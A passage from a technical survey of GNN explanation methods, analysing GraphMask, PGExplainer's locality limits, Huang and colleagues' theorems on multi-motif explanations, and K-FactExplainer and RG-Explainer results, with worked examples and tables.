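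GraphMask removed 73% of the messages and changed the model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Most of the messages it kept in the first layer came from complement edges, but it kept none from those edges in the second or third. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the model uses these edges once, to collect general context. A single weight per edge could not represent this pattern, because it would keep complement edges in every layer or in none.

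They also checked whether GraphMask identified the right layers. Disabling the first layer reduced accuracy by 26 points, compared with 7 for the last. With a shared network, GraphMask placed about half of the retained messages in the first layer. When it optimised each example separately, it placed only 0.4% in the first layer and 91% in the last. Layerwise masks therefore don't guarantee that an explanation assigns importance to the right layer, and in this test GraphMask did so only with the shared network.

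GraphMask's early decisions are even more local than PGExplainer's scores. It uses the two nodes' vectors after layer k − 1 to determine whether to keep a message between them in layer k. In the first layer, these are just the nodes' input vectors, while PGExplainer always uses final embeddings.

*SliceGX* examines a GNN's layers to find where a prediction went wrong. It applies the GNN's final classifier to the embeddings from an earlier layer, then looks for a subgraph that accounts for the resulting label. In one example, a three-layer GNN wrongly labels a fraudulent review as benign. The label is still correct after the second layer, and the explanations point to a benign review three hops away that enters the computation only at the third layer. *SliceGX* suggests retraining the third layer or using a two-layer GNN.

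This kind of diagnosis applies the classifier to vectors from earlier layers, which is questionable because the classifier was trained on vectors from the last layer. Nothing in ordinary training ensures that earlier vectors represent information in the same way. A wrong label after layer 1 could mean that the GNN had already made a mistake, or just that the classifier does not work on that layer's vectors.

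### Finding the most important path

Some predictions depend on a chain of edges, and the layered graph lets a program search for the most important chain without listing every walk. In the simplest case, each node has one non-negative number and each connection multiplies it by a non-negative factor. The best path to a copy of a node then extends the best path to one of that copy's predecessors, so the program can work through the layers in order, store one best path per copy, and consider each connection only once.

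Real embeddings contain many numbers, which makes paths harder to compare. An earlier method, AMP-ave, averages over these numbers at every step, while He et al. keep them separate until the final layer. They state that this finds the most relevant path exactly for any GNN without skip connections, and that the running time is proportional to L(|V| + |E|) multiplied by the time a matrix multiplication takes.

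They tested both methods on the four-layer Infection model, for which the correct explanation is the path from the nearest infected node. The graph has 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and about four incoming edges per node, so roughly 256 four-step walks end at each node. The new search recovered 99.07% of the true infection paths, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave. Their average running times were almost the same, at 8.12 and 8.18 seconds.

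This is strong evidence that averaging caused most of AMP-ave's mistakes, although the test conditions were favourable. The GNN classified every node correctly, and He and colleagues included only nodes with a single shortest infection path. A decision that combines many paths, such as counting a node's red and blue neighbours, would have no single correct path to recover.

### How far trained GNNs reach

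An embedding can draw on nodes up to L hops away, but most of its information may come from much closer. *Reachability is not enough* (Bianchi, 2026) measures the influence of each input node by how strongly a small change in its features affects the output. The realized range is the smallest radius that contains a chosen share of the total influence, such as 90%. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the average distance, weighting each node by its influence.

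In a GNN with three summing layers, the embedding of a node in the middle of a long path includes the node's own feature 7 times, each neighbour's feature 6 times, each feature two hops away 3 times, and each feature three hops away once. Only 2 of these 27 contributions come from three hops away. The 90% range is two hops, and the average distance is 1.1 hops.

Adding layers often extends a GNN's effective range only slowly. Bianchi shows that when a GNN repeatedly averages over neighbours, most of the influence after T steps typically comes from within about √T hops, because most walks go back and forth. Doubling the range therefore takes about four times as many steps. This does not hold for all local methods, since filters that combine positive and negative contributions can cover a given range in a number of steps nearly proportional to it.

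The square-root rule also depends on the graph's shape, because walks spread faster on some graphs than on others. In the tree with ten neighbours per node, 810 of the 1,331 walks of a three-layer GNN start three hops away. Together, these distant nodes have most of the influence, but each contributes less than 0.1%.

Such a neighbourhood is also hard to compress. The GNNs that Luo and colleagues trained have 10 input features per node and embeddings of 20 numbers. A full neighbourhood of 911 nodes would contain 9,110 input numbers, so an embedding must lose most of the detail. Over-squashing is the loss of information from distant nodes when more and more signals must pass through vectors of fixed width. Bamberger and colleagues credit Alon and Yahav with introducing the concept in 2020, and note that later work linked it to weak influence between poorly connected nodes.

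Bianchi points out that weak influence alone does not prove over-squashing. The task may not require distant information, or the model may not have learned to use it. In Bianchi's controlled tasks, models with similar theoretical reach used distant inputs very differently, and a low average error could hide failures on the most distant ones.

Training methods can also shorten the distance over which nodes influence each other. *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) examines DropEdge, which removes random edges during training, and two related methods. On 100 molecular graphs, with six linear layers, the calculated influence between nodes fell polynomially with distance. DropEdge increased a node's influence on itself and its immediate neighbours but reduced its influence on more distant nodes. With DropAgg, one of the related methods, nodes six hops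 apart had almost no influence on each other at drop rates above 0.7. These figures come from the propagation matrices of simplified networks, so they describe the tendencies of the architecture more than the behaviour of a trained GNN.

Researchers also disagree about which real tasks require information from distant nodes. Bamberger and colleagues criticise the widely used Long Range Graph Benchmark for relying on graph size and intuition about each field as evidence of long-range dependence. A large graph makes such dependence possible, but a GNN may still solve the task with local information.

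When the embeddings' effective reach is short, the formal limit is a less useful guide to which nodes influence PGExplainer's scores. A score can formally depend on a node four hops away, but the embeddings may retain almost nothing about that node. This matters little in node classification, because the GNN's prediction relies on an embedding that also retains little about distant nodes. In graph classification, however, the readout can still combine strong signals from opposite ends of the graph.

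For graph classification, Bamberger and colleagues therefore use second derivatives, which measure how much the effect of one node's features depends on another's. If the readout is a sum and the classifier is linear, two nodes can interact only if both affect the same embedding, which requires them to be within 2L hops of each other. A non-linear classifier after the readout removes that limit.

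Both teams base their measures on node features. In BA-Shapes and other datasets where the GNN can use only the graph's structure, measuring its reach would require changing edges at different distances instead.

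## What can local edge scores not express?

When PGExplainer explains a node's label, the limit on what each edge score can depend on does no harm, because the prediction also depends only on the node's computation graph. The scoring network also receives the target node's embedding, so the score of an edge on one side of the target can depend on a motif on the other side, to the extent that the embedding encodes that motif.

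When a model predicts a graph's label, the readout can depend on both of two nitro groups at opposite ends of a large molecule, but no single edge score can. Whether this is a problem depends on whether a good explanation of the molecule would contain one group or both. Huang and colleagues use information theory to define the best explanation, and argue from this definition that local explainers are suboptimal.

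### The information bottleneck and its trivial solution

The graph information bottleneck (GIB) is the principle that an explanation should carry little information about the input graph but much about the label. Huang and colleagues look for a rule that turns each graph G into an explanation G′ and minimises

$$I(G, G') + \alpha\, H(Y \mid G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}|G'| \le \gamma.$$

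The mutual information I(G, G′) measures how much the explanation reveals about the graph, and H(Y | G′) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains given the explanation. The number α sets the balance between the two. The budget γ limits the average number of edges in an explanation.

Their Theorem 1 states that this objective has useless optimal solutions whenever the graph determines the label, and more generally when a single best guess h(G) contains all the graph's information about the label. Suppose the best explanation of each mutagenic molecule is one of its own chemical groups. The proof replaces this group with one drawn at random from the explanations of all mutagenic molecules, using only the molecule's label. The new explanation has the same size on average and predicts the label equally well. It also reveals no more about the molecule than the old one, because it can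 reveal only the label. It is therefore also optimal, although it explains nothing.

Huang and colleagues respond by changing the second term:

$$I(G, G') + \alpha\, \text{CE}(Y, f(G')),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and f is the GNN. Now the GNN itself has to give the right label when it receives the explanation. This excludes arbitrary codes. Suppose every molecule in a dataset contains a certain carbon–carbon bond. An explainer could output that bond for mutagenic molecules and nothing for the others, which would reveal the label perfectly and satisfy the original objective. But the GNN would not predict "mutagenic" from one carbon–carbon bond. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already used a cross-entropy of this kind. Huang and colleagues note that earlier work justified it as an approximation to the original objective, not as a correction.

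However, the change does not exclude the construction in the proof of Theorem 1. Among mutagenic molecules, the randomly drawn groups have the same distribution as the original explanations, so the GNN labels them correctly just as often, and the cross-entropy is the same. The requirement that an explanation be a subgraph of the input does exclude these groups, since a molecule might not contain the group drawn for it. Huang and colleagues include this requirement when they define the task, but the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use it. A sound objective needs both the subgraph requirement, which excludes groups from other molecules, and the cross-entropy, which excludes codes such as the shared bond.

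### Theorem 2: several motifs far apart

Huang and colleagues then study a simple type of graph classification. The process that generates a graph inserts each of s possible motifs independently, motif i with probability $p_i$. The label is 1 if the process inserts at least one motif and 0 otherwise. The rest of the graph is random, and each possible edge appears with the same probability p, below one half. The motifs are more than r hops apart, and each is at least as likely to be inserted as to arise by chance from the random edges.

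They describe MUTAG as an example with two motifs, NH<sub>2</sub> and NO<sub>2</sub>. MUTAG fits their formula only loosely, because each motif in the formula occupies fixed nodes. If a nitro group could attach at five places in a molecule, the formula would need five motifs for it.

Theorem 2 has three parts:

- **Part (a)** identifies the best possible classifier, which predicts 1 exactly when the graph contains at least one motif. The proof compares the two ways a motif can have got there. Because deliberate inclusion is at least as likely as chance, label 1 is more probable whenever a motif is present.
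- **Part (b)** concerns r-local explainers, which decide whether to include a node from its r-hop neighbourhood. It states that none of them is optimal for this classifier under the modified objective, if α is large enough and γ equals the number of edges in the largest motif. With a large α, preserving the prediction matters most, so the explanation of a graph with label 1 has to contain a motif. A local explainer cannot check whether the graph has another motif elsewhere, so it has to treat each motif as if it were the only one. Huang and colleagues argue that keeping every motif would break the size budget.
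- **Part (c)** states that a combination of at most s local explainers can be optimal. In the proof, explainer i outputs motif i if the graph contains it and nothing otherwise, and a selector passes on the first motif present. Each explainer needs a radius equal to the motif's diameter, because a node at one end has to check that the other end is there.

The selector in part (c) is not local, because it depends on which motifs are present anywhere in the graph. According to the theorem, local explainers can therefore find motifs but can't choose between them. Huang and colleagues based K-FactExplainer, which combines several scoring networks, on this idea.

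Two of the assumptions conflict. The argument only works if the distance condition holds in the complete input graph, but a random background can make this unlikely. For example, two rings of six nodes each have 36 possible edges between them. If each of these edges appears with probability 0.1, at least one is present in 98% of graphs, and the rings are then only one hop apart. The argument fits sparse graphs such as molecules much better.

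### Does keeping every motif break the budget?

The proof of part (b) is only an outline, and its last step does not hold in general. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose two motifs have six edges each and are each present with probability 0.3, and ignore motifs that arise by chance. An explainer that keeps every motif then uses 2 × 0.3 × 6 = 3.6 edges on average, which is within the budget of 6. For motifs of equal size, the budget rules out keeping all of them only if their probabilities add up to more than 1.

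The conclusion of part (b) still holds in this example, but because of the compression term I(G, G′). These are four rules for explaining graphs with label 1, all of which preserve the GNN's prediction:

| Explanation | Average edges | Information about the graph (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| every motif present | 3.6 | 1.76 |
| the first motif present | 3.06 | 1.50 |
| one of the motifs present, chosen at random | 3.06 | 1.42 |
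| always motif 1, even if the graph lacks it | 3.06 | 1.00 |

Keeping every motif shows whether each of the two is present, while keeping only the first hides whether the second is there too. A local explainer that always preserves the prediction has to keep every motif, so its explanations carry at least 1.76 bits. The second and third rules do better. The fourth rule, which is again the trivial solution, scores best under the modified objective, and only the subgraph requirement excludes it.

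The table also shows a gap in the proof of part (c). The proof shows that the selector minimises the cross-entropy, but not that it minimises the whole objective. Choosing a motif at random carries less information than always taking the first. A random selector would close the gap in this example, since it still passes on the output of one of the local explainers.

With three six-edge motifs, each present with probability 0.5, the budget argument holds. Keeping every motif takes 9 edges on average, which exceeds the budget of 6. A local explainer could meet the budget by always dropping the third motif, but it would lose the prediction in the 12.5% of graphs that contain only that one. Keeping only the first motif that is present in each graph takes 5.25 edges on average and never loses the prediction.

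If the budget limited the size of each explanation instead of the average size, it would also exclude keeping every motif, because two six-edge motifs in one graph would exceed it. Huang and colleagues chose an average to avoid imposing an exact maximum size.

### Is one motif better than two?

PGExplainer's loss does not contain I(G, G′), so the difference between 1.76 and 1.42 bits does not directly affect training. The size penalty in the loss favours one motif over two, but a person who wants to understand the GNN may not prefer the explanation with one motif.

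*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives arguments for and against showing a single motif. It studies GNNs that select a subgraph and classify it, but its definitions apply to any graph classifier. In support of showing one motif, it proves a result for labels that depend on the presence of some motif. If an explanation is the smallest subgraph that preserves a positive prediction, adding back any other part of the graph cannot change that prediction.

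They also prove that such an explanation can lack necessity entirely, for example when it shows only one of two motifs that are each sufficient. An explanation has some necessity only if it overlaps with every subgraph that is sufficient by itself. An explanation that shows both motifs meets this condition.

The explanation that is suboptimal under Theorem 2 shows everything the GNN could have relied on, so it is the better explanation for a chemist who wants to make a molecule safe by removing its harmful groups. Part (b) shows a weakness of PGExplainer only if users want the smallest explanation rather than all the evidence.

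### How choosing the top K edges can escape the theorem

Theorem 2 covers only explainers whose decisions are local, and keeping the K highest-scoring edges is not a local decision. This step can replace the selector in part (c). Suppose motifs A and B have six edges each, all of A's edges score higher than all of B's, and all of B's score higher than the other edges in the graph. With K = 6, the explanation is A if the graph contains A, and B if it contains only B. This is the rule "keep the first motif present", with the order set by the scores, so the explanation contains exactly one motif even though every score is local.

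Taking the top six edges doesn't always isolate one motif. If A has only four edges, the top six contain A and two edges of B. If the scores of A and B overlap, the top six may contain only part of each motif. PGExplainer's training doesn't prevent this, because it uses sampled edge weights and no cut-off. In a graph without any motif, the top six edges are arbitrary. They don't change the prediction, but the user sees six meaningless edges unless the explainer also requires a minimum score.

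On MUTAG, K = 2 would be the right size, since NH<sub>2</sub> and NO<sub>2</sub> groups each have two bonds. Luo and colleagues used K = 10, which is enough for five such groups, so PGExplainer can show every group in most molecules without having to choose between them.

### Two identical copies of a motif

The top-K rule needs edges to have different scores, but scores computed from local information are sometimes forced to be equal. *Position-aware Graph Neural Networks* (You, Ying and Leskovec, 2019) points out that a GNN gives two nodes the same embedding if their neighbourhoods have the same structure, even if the nodes are in very different parts of the graph. The paper leaves node features aside, but the same holds if the features match too. *GraphReach* (2020) gives an example with a two-layer graph convolutional network and two nodes whose 2-hop neighbourhoods are identical. For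 the embeddings to be equal, the nodes at the boundary of these neighbourhoods must also have matching numbers of neighbours, because the network normalises by degree.

Consider a chain of 20 nodes in which nodes 5, 6, 15 and 16 have the feature 1 and all others have 0. With two summing layers, these four nodes all have the embedding 5. The scoring network receives the same input, [5; 5], for the edge between nodes 5 and 6 and the edge between nodes 15 and 16, so it has to give both edges the same score, whatever its weights are.

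The explanation can then include one copy without the other only through an arbitrary tie-break or by chance. If each copy has six edges and each edge is drawn independently, the chance of drawing all of one copy and none of the other is at most 1 in 2,048. GNNExplainer can keep a single copy because its edge weights start from different random values.

This is often harmless. If either copy is enough for the prediction and the GNN treats both alike, equal scores are accurate.

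But edges with identical scores can also differ in importance. Suppose the feature of node 9 in the chain changes from 0 to 100, and the GNN subtracts 100 from every node's total after the second layer, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the embeddings for the readout. Node 9 is three hops from node 6, so the totals at nodes 5 and 6 are still 5, the same as at nodes 15 and 16. All four embeddings become 0, and the edge between nodes 5 and 6 still has the same score as the edge between nodes 15 and 16. Node 7, however, has a total of 103. Removing the edge between nodes 5 and 6 lowers this total to 102 and reduces the readout by 1. Removing the edge between nodes 15 and 16 doesn't change the readout, because every total nearby is far below 100.

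An edge can affect the embeddings of nodes other than its endpoints. With L layers, removing an edge can change the embeddings of nodes up to L − 1 hops from it, and those embeddings depend on nodes up to L hops further away. The edge's importance can therefore depend on nodes up to 2L − 1 hops from its nearer endpoint, even before the readout combines the embeddings, but its score can depend only on nodes within L hops.

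"Position-aware Graph Neural Networks" (You et al.) describes nodes with equivalent neighbourhoods as quite common in molecules and social networks. More layers help to distinguish these nodes if their neighbourhoods differ further out, but not if the whole graph is symmetric. The paper proposes a different GNN, which measures each node's distance to randomly chosen sets of anchor nodes. This can distinguish the nodes, but it does not help someone who has to explain an existing GNN.

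### Labels that need two motifs, or the absence of one

In Huang and colleagues' setting, any one motif is enough for label 1, but in other datasets the label depends on a combination of fragments. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) uses four artificial datasets in which a molecule is active only if it contains three particular fragments, for example a benzene ring, an alkyne and an amino group. The paper models these rules on real binding patterns. For example, most molecules that bind to the enzyme soluble epoxide hydrolase have both an amide and a urea group. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) defines 16 sets of labels by the presence or absence of combinations of fragments.

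The table compares three GNNs that exactly follow different rules about two distant motifs, A and B. For each GNN, it gives the smallest subgraph that keeps the label predicted for the whole graph. For graphs with label 0, this subgraph is empty, because an empty graph also has label 0.

| Rule for label 1 | Graph with A only | Graph with B only | Graph with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | either one |
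| A and B | nothing | nothing | both |
| A but not B | A | nothing | nothing |

The three rules lead to different explanations. But a local explainer that must always preserve the prediction has to keep each motif wherever it occurs under both "A or B", because the other motif might be missing, and "A and B", because the other might be present.

Under "A but not B", the explainer has to keep A when A is alone, so it also keeps A when B is present. It then has to keep B too, since otherwise the explanation would have label 1 while the graph has label 0. Because it keeps B when A is present, it also keeps B when A is absent. The smallest local explanation of any graph therefore consists of every motif present in it, for all three GNNs. The highlighted edges show which motifs the GNN responds to but not how it combines them. A user would have to work that out from the predicted labels.

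If motifs A and B each occur independently in 30% of graphs, then 9% of graphs contain both and 21% contain only A. Under the rule "A and B", a local explainer that correctly highlights A in graphs with both motifs also highlights it in graphs with only A, where the GNN predicts 0 because B is missing. Keeping only the top K edges does not help. If each motif has six edges, K has to be 12 to show both, so the explanation for a graph with only A includes A and six unrelated edges.

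Real GNNs may not follow such rules exactly. In the 2018 chemistry paper, a GNN with perfect predictions on held-out data still predicted binding for some molecules that did not satisfy the rule behind the labels. If a GNN had learned to rely on A alone, highlighting A in a molecule without B could be a correct explanation.

Edge scores also can't express the absence of a motif, a limit unrelated to locality. If a GNN predicts "non-mutagenic" because a molecule has no nitro group, there is no edge to highlight. Reversing the target label helps GNNExplainer recover evidence against a prediction, but it doesn't help here because the missing motif still has no edges.

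Azzolin and colleagues give the example of a graph with three nodes and one edge, and a classifier that checks whether every node has a neighbour. The classifier outputs "no" because the third node has none, so a user would expect the explanation to show that node. But each of the three nodes has no neighbour when viewed alone, so any of them is an equally small explanation. An edge mask could not point to the third node anyway, because no edge touches it.

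### When different neighbourhoods get the same embedding

Locality means that distant information never reaches an embedding. Lossy aggregation is a separate problem, in which the GNN merges the information that does reach an embedding, so that different neighbourhoods get the same embedding.

If one node has neighbours with the values 1 and 3, and another has two neighbours with the value 2, both sums are 4 and both means are 2. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) states that a plain sum can give different collections of neighbours the same result, but that encoding each value first can prevent this. For example, replacing each value x with 10<sup>x</sup> gives sums of 1,010 and 200. No encoding lets the mean or the maximum distinguish all collections, since neither changes if every neighbour appears twice.

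Xu and colleagues prove that a suitable encoding for sums exists if the number of neighbours is bounded and the possible features can be listed. Many GNNs encode each neighbour with a single set of weights and then replace negative results with zero, which is not always enough to tell different neighbourhoods apart. For example, with a positive weight w, neighbours with values 1 and 3 give w + 3w, and two neighbours with value 2 give 2w + 2w. Both totals are 4w, and if w is negative, both are zero.

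In the extreme case, all nodes have the same feature and the GNN averages over neighbours, so every node has the same embedding, whatever the graph looks like. Xu and colleagues tested this on graphs of Reddit discussions. In a dataset with two labels, averaging GNNs classified 50% of the graphs correctly, while summing GNNs reached 92%. PGExplainer would have to give every edge in these graphs the same score if the GNN used averaging, but there is little to explain in predictions that are no better than guessing.

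A more serious case is a GNN whose readout is informative although its embeddings do not distinguish important edges from unimportant ones. Take a path of five nodes with the features 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, and a GNN with one layer that adds each node's feature to those of its neighbors and a readout that sums the embeddings. All five embeddings are 10, so the readout is 50 and PGExplainer has to give all four edges the same score. But removing the edge between nodes 3 and 4 leaves the readout at 50, because both nodes have the feature 0 and add nothing to each other's embeddings. Removing any other edge lowers the readout to 40.

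The computation graphs of nodes 3 and 4 include both nodes' features, so locality is not the cause. If each embedding stored the node's own feature and its neighbours' total as two separate numbers, the scoring network could identify the irrelevant edge by the zeros at both ends. GNNExplainer doesn't have this problem on the path, because it measures how each edge's weight affects the output.

*Discriminative structural graph classification* (Seo, Loukas and Perraudin, 2019) derives a worst-case lower bound on the embedding size needed to avoid such mergers. Suppose each neighbour has d features that can vary over at least a ball of radius 1, and the aggregation must separate all collections of neighbours that differ by more than a tolerance δ. Its output then needs at least $(1/2\delta)^d$ numbers. For the 10 input features in Luo and colleagues' GNNs and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about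 9.8 million numbers, while the embeddings in those GNNs have 20.

The bound is much less of a concern for a particular dataset. Seo and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable encoding, a sum of t numbers can separate any t given collections, however many neighbours each contains, but they stress that a GNN may not learn such an encoding. Graphs whose nodes have no informative features also contain far fewer different neighbourhoods than the worst case allows.

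An embedding can lose most of the details of a neighbourhood and still reveal whether the node belongs to a house or a cycle. Huang and colleagues therefore make too strong a general claim when they conclude that explainers based on node embeddings would be suboptimal even if the label depends on a single motif. Mergers harm the ranking of edges only if they give an edge that matters the same inputs as one that does not, as on the path. How often that happens depends on the GNN and the data.

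## Can an explainer be given a view of the whole graph?

Theorem 2 suggests that locality can be remedied by keeping the local scores and using a component with access to the whole graph to determine how they are combined. Huang and colleagues built K-FactExplainer on this idea. Other explainers do not score edges separately, but search for whole subgraphs, grow them or test the effect of removing them.

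### How K-FactExplainer mixes scoring networks

K-FactExplainer has k scoring networks, each of the kind PGExplainer uses. It calculates the edge probabilities as follows:

1. Run the GNN on the graph and collect the node embeddings.
2. For every edge (i, j), let each scoring network t turn $[z_i; z_j]$ into a probability $\theta_{ij}^t$.
3. Join all the node embeddings into one graph embedding. A further network, $\Psi_0$, turns it into k weights $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ that add up to 1.
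4. Mix the probabilities of each edge with these weights:

$$\bar\theta_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{k} p_t\,\theta_{ij}^t.$$

Training then works as in PGExplainer, with graphs drawn from the mixed probabilities. The graph embedding contains 20 numbers for every node, but an ordinary network needs a fixed number of inputs, so graphs of different sizes need padding or pooling first.

The weights can depend on any node, so an edge can have different probabilities in two graphs that differ only far from it. The explainer can therefore handle the rule "A and B", where the GNN predicts label 1 only if two distant motifs are both present. A local explainer has to highlight A even if B is missing. With k = 2, one scoring network can give all motif edges a high probability and the other can give every edge a low one. $\Psi_0$ then puts all the weight on the first network if both motifs are present, and on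 the second otherwise.

However, the optimal explanation in Theorem 2 is always the output of one local explainer, whereas K-FactExplainer averages its networks' edge probabilities and then draws each edge independently. Suppose one network highlights a six-edge motif A, another highlights a six-edge motif B, and both have a weight of 0.5. All 12 edges then have a probability of 0.5, and only one draw in 2,048 contains one complete motif and no edges from the other. K-FactExplainer can select a single network's output only if it learns weights close to 0 and 1.

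It also can't distinguish between identical copies of a motif. If two edges have the same pair of embeddings, every scoring network gives them the same probability. The weights apply to the whole graph, so the mixed probabilities are also the same, however large k is.

### How many networks are enough?

Proposition 2 bounds k for the kind of task that Theorem 2 describes. Suppose k* sets of nodes always contain every node of the inserted motifs, and no set has a diameter (the longest distance between any two of its nodes) larger than the largest motif diameter. Then k* local explainers are enough. One set per motif is sufficient, so k never has to exceed the number of motifs, provided that the GNN has at least as many layers as the largest motif diameter. A nitro group has a diameter of 2 and a six-atom ring has a diameter of 3, so three layers are enough for both. A 3-by-3 grid has a diameter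 of 4 and would need four layers.

The formal definition contains a mistake. It defines a collection of sets as minimal if it uses the smallest possible diameter, but sets of one node each have a diameter of zero and together always cover the graph. Huang and colleagues must mean the smallest number of sets. Their proof also requires each motif to lie entirely inside one set, because the explainer for a set outputs only the motif edges within it.

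More seriously, the proposition concerns local explanation functions in general, not networks that read embeddings. In Theorem 2's setting, every motif occupies fixed nodes, and a local function may treat nodes 5 and 15 differently even if their surroundings look the same. A scoring network cannot do this, so the proposition does not guarantee that k scoring networks can produce the best explanation.

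Since the motifs are usually unknown, Huang and colleagues estimate k from the output of another explainer, for which they use PGExplainer:

1. Explain every training graph and list the nodes in each explanation.
2. Take the listed node with the fewest neighbours, remove everything within a fixed number of hops from the list, and add 1 to a count.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty.
4. Use the highest count from any graph as the estimate of k.

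This procedure can overestimate k. If an explanation is a path of five nodes and the procedure removes one hop at a time, it starts at the two ends and counts three, although two would be enough because the neighbourhoods of nodes 2 and 4 cover the path. Stray edges in PGExplainer's output also increase the count, and a single poor explanation can determine the estimate because the procedure takes the maximum. The explanations must also be hard masks, because a soft mask gives every edge some weight and would put every node on the list.

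### Results on the six standard datasets

Huang and colleagues tested K-FactExplainer on three-layer GNNs with 20-dimensional embeddings and averaged ten runs with different random starts. The table gives the AUC for several values of k. The last column gives the AUC from their main comparison with other explainers, for which they chose k by hand.

| Dataset | PGExplainer | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 60 | Main comparison |
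|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-Community | 0.825 | 0.850 | 0.902 | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.974 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.760 | 0.758 | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.679 | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.566 | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.578 | 0.588 | 0.821 |
| MUTAG | 0.843 | 0.769 | 0.895 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.915 |

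The figures for BA-2motifs are inconsistent. The main comparison gives 0.821, but the highest figure for any k from 1 to 60 is 0.588. If 0.588 is correct, K-FactExplainer hardly improves on PGExplainer on BA-2motifs, one of only two graph-classification datasets here. BA-Community has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind.

The PGExplainer column is also a doubtful baseline. With k = 1, the only weight has to be 1, so K-FactExplainer has the same form as PGExplainer, yet their scores differ by 0.074 on MUTAG. Most of the PGExplainer figures were probably copied from *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2021), since they match to the third decimal. For BA-2motifs, however, that paper reported 0.133, while the column gives 0.566.

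K-FactExplainer with k = 1 is therefore the better comparison. On MUTAG, going from one network to ten raises the AUC from 0.769 to 0.915, far more than the variation between runs would explain. The improvement over PGExplainer's 0.843 is less certain, because with a standard deviation of 0.162 for PGExplainer, ten runs are too few to separate the two averages clearly.

### Is the improvement due to locality?

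Of the six datasets, only MUTAG can have several motifs in one graph that are each enough to determine its label. But the steadiest improvement with k is on BA-Community, a node-classification task that Theorem 2 does not cover.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gains on tasks with a single motif to lossy aggregation, in which the GNN merges different neighbourhoods into similar embeddings. To test this, they widened the GNN's hidden layers from 20 to 80 units so that the embeddings could retain more information. Adding scoring networks then made almost no difference. On BA-Community, the AUC was 0.893 with one scoring network and 0.897 with 60, and on Tree-Cycles it stayed at about 0.87.

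This result fits their explanation, but it has another plausible cause. If the scoring network follows PGExplainer's design for node classification, widening the embeddings also increases its adjustable weights from 3,969 to 15,489, so a single network may be large enough to learn what previously took several. Lossy aggregation also can't explain why the narrow GNN had the highest score on BA-Community, reaching 0.952 with 60 scoring networks, while the wide one reached at most 0.899. More scoring networks can make better use of the information in the embeddings, but they can't recover information that is missing from all of them.

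Averaging may also help, because ten networks with different random starts tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The standard deviation on MUTAG fell from 0.119 with one network to 0.010 with 60, as one would expect from averaging.

Replacing the output of $\Psi_0$ with k constants could distinguish between these explanations. The mixed probability of an edge would then be local again, depending only on the embeddings of its endpoints, while the number of scoring networks stayed the same. Any improvement that remained could not come from a view of the whole graph. Huang and colleagues vary k but do not report this comparison.

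The paper's closest test of Theorem 2 uses a new dataset, BA-4motifs, with 1,000 graphs, two labels and two motifs for each label. Coverage is calculated from the k top-ranked edges, where k is the number of edges in the largest motif. It is the largest number of those edges that belong to any one motif in the graph, divided by k.

| Explainer | Coverage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.114 | 0.737 |
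| PGExplainer | 0.433 | 0.755 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 1 | 0.442 | 0.761 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 2 | 0.615 | 0.772 |
| K-FactExplainer, k = 3 | 0.712 | 0.789 |

Coverage can rise much more than the AUC because it depends on how the ranking orders the edges of different motifs relative to each other. Suppose a graph contains two six-edge motifs and all 12 edges rank above the rest, so the AUC is 1. If the ranking alternates between the motifs, the top six edges contain three of each, and coverage is 0.5. If all six edges of one motif come first, coverage is 1. The results therefore suggest that K-FactExplainer tends to rank one motif's edges above the other's, in line with Theorem 2.

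But a single local network can reach full coverage without a view of the whole graph, by scoring every edge of one motif above every edge of the other. Using several scoring networks may simply make such an order easier to learn, with or without $\Psi_0$. This result is the strongest evidence for K-FactExplainer, but it does not show that overcoming locality produced the improvement.

The additional networks add little time to each explanation, because they all share one run of the GNN. Explaining a MUTAG molecule took 2.48 milliseconds with PGExplainer, 2.78 with ten scoring networks and 5.79 with 60. On BA-Shapes, the time rose from 4.27 to 5.75 milliseconds. These figures exclude training.

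### Choosing a starting node and growing a subgraph

Shan and colleagues' RG-Explainer separates the choice of location from the choice of edges. To explain a graph's label, a small network scores each node from its embedding and the whole graph's embedding, and the highest-scoring node becomes the starting point. A second network then adds neighbouring nodes one at a time until it outputs a stop signal. Shan and colleagues train both networks by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the GNN's prediction for the finished subgraph and on penalties for its size and shape.

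Only the choice of the starting node uses the whole graph. At each later step, the second network receives only the nodes already in the explanation and their neighbours. This procedure is close to the selector in Theorem 2, which picks one local explanation. It also handles identical copies better than edge scores do. If two nitro groups are indistinguishable, the tie affects only the choice of starting node, and growing the explanation from that node can produce one complete group instead of parts of both.

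If RG-Explainer chooses a bad starting node, the mistake is hard to correct. The starting node was in the motif for about 84% of MUTAG graphs and 66% of BA-2motifs graphs. A random choice would land in the motif for 20% of BA-2motifs graphs, since the motif has five of the 25 nodes. RG-Explainer's AUC was 0.873 on MUTAG and 0.657 on BA-2motifs. The method also has to produce a connected subgraph, so it can show two distant motifs only by including a path between them.

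For node classification, Shan and colleagues first extract the target node's computation graph, then start from that node. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also uses reinforcement learning, and reports results better than or comparable to those of earlier explainers on three graph-classification datasets.

### Scoring whole subgraphs

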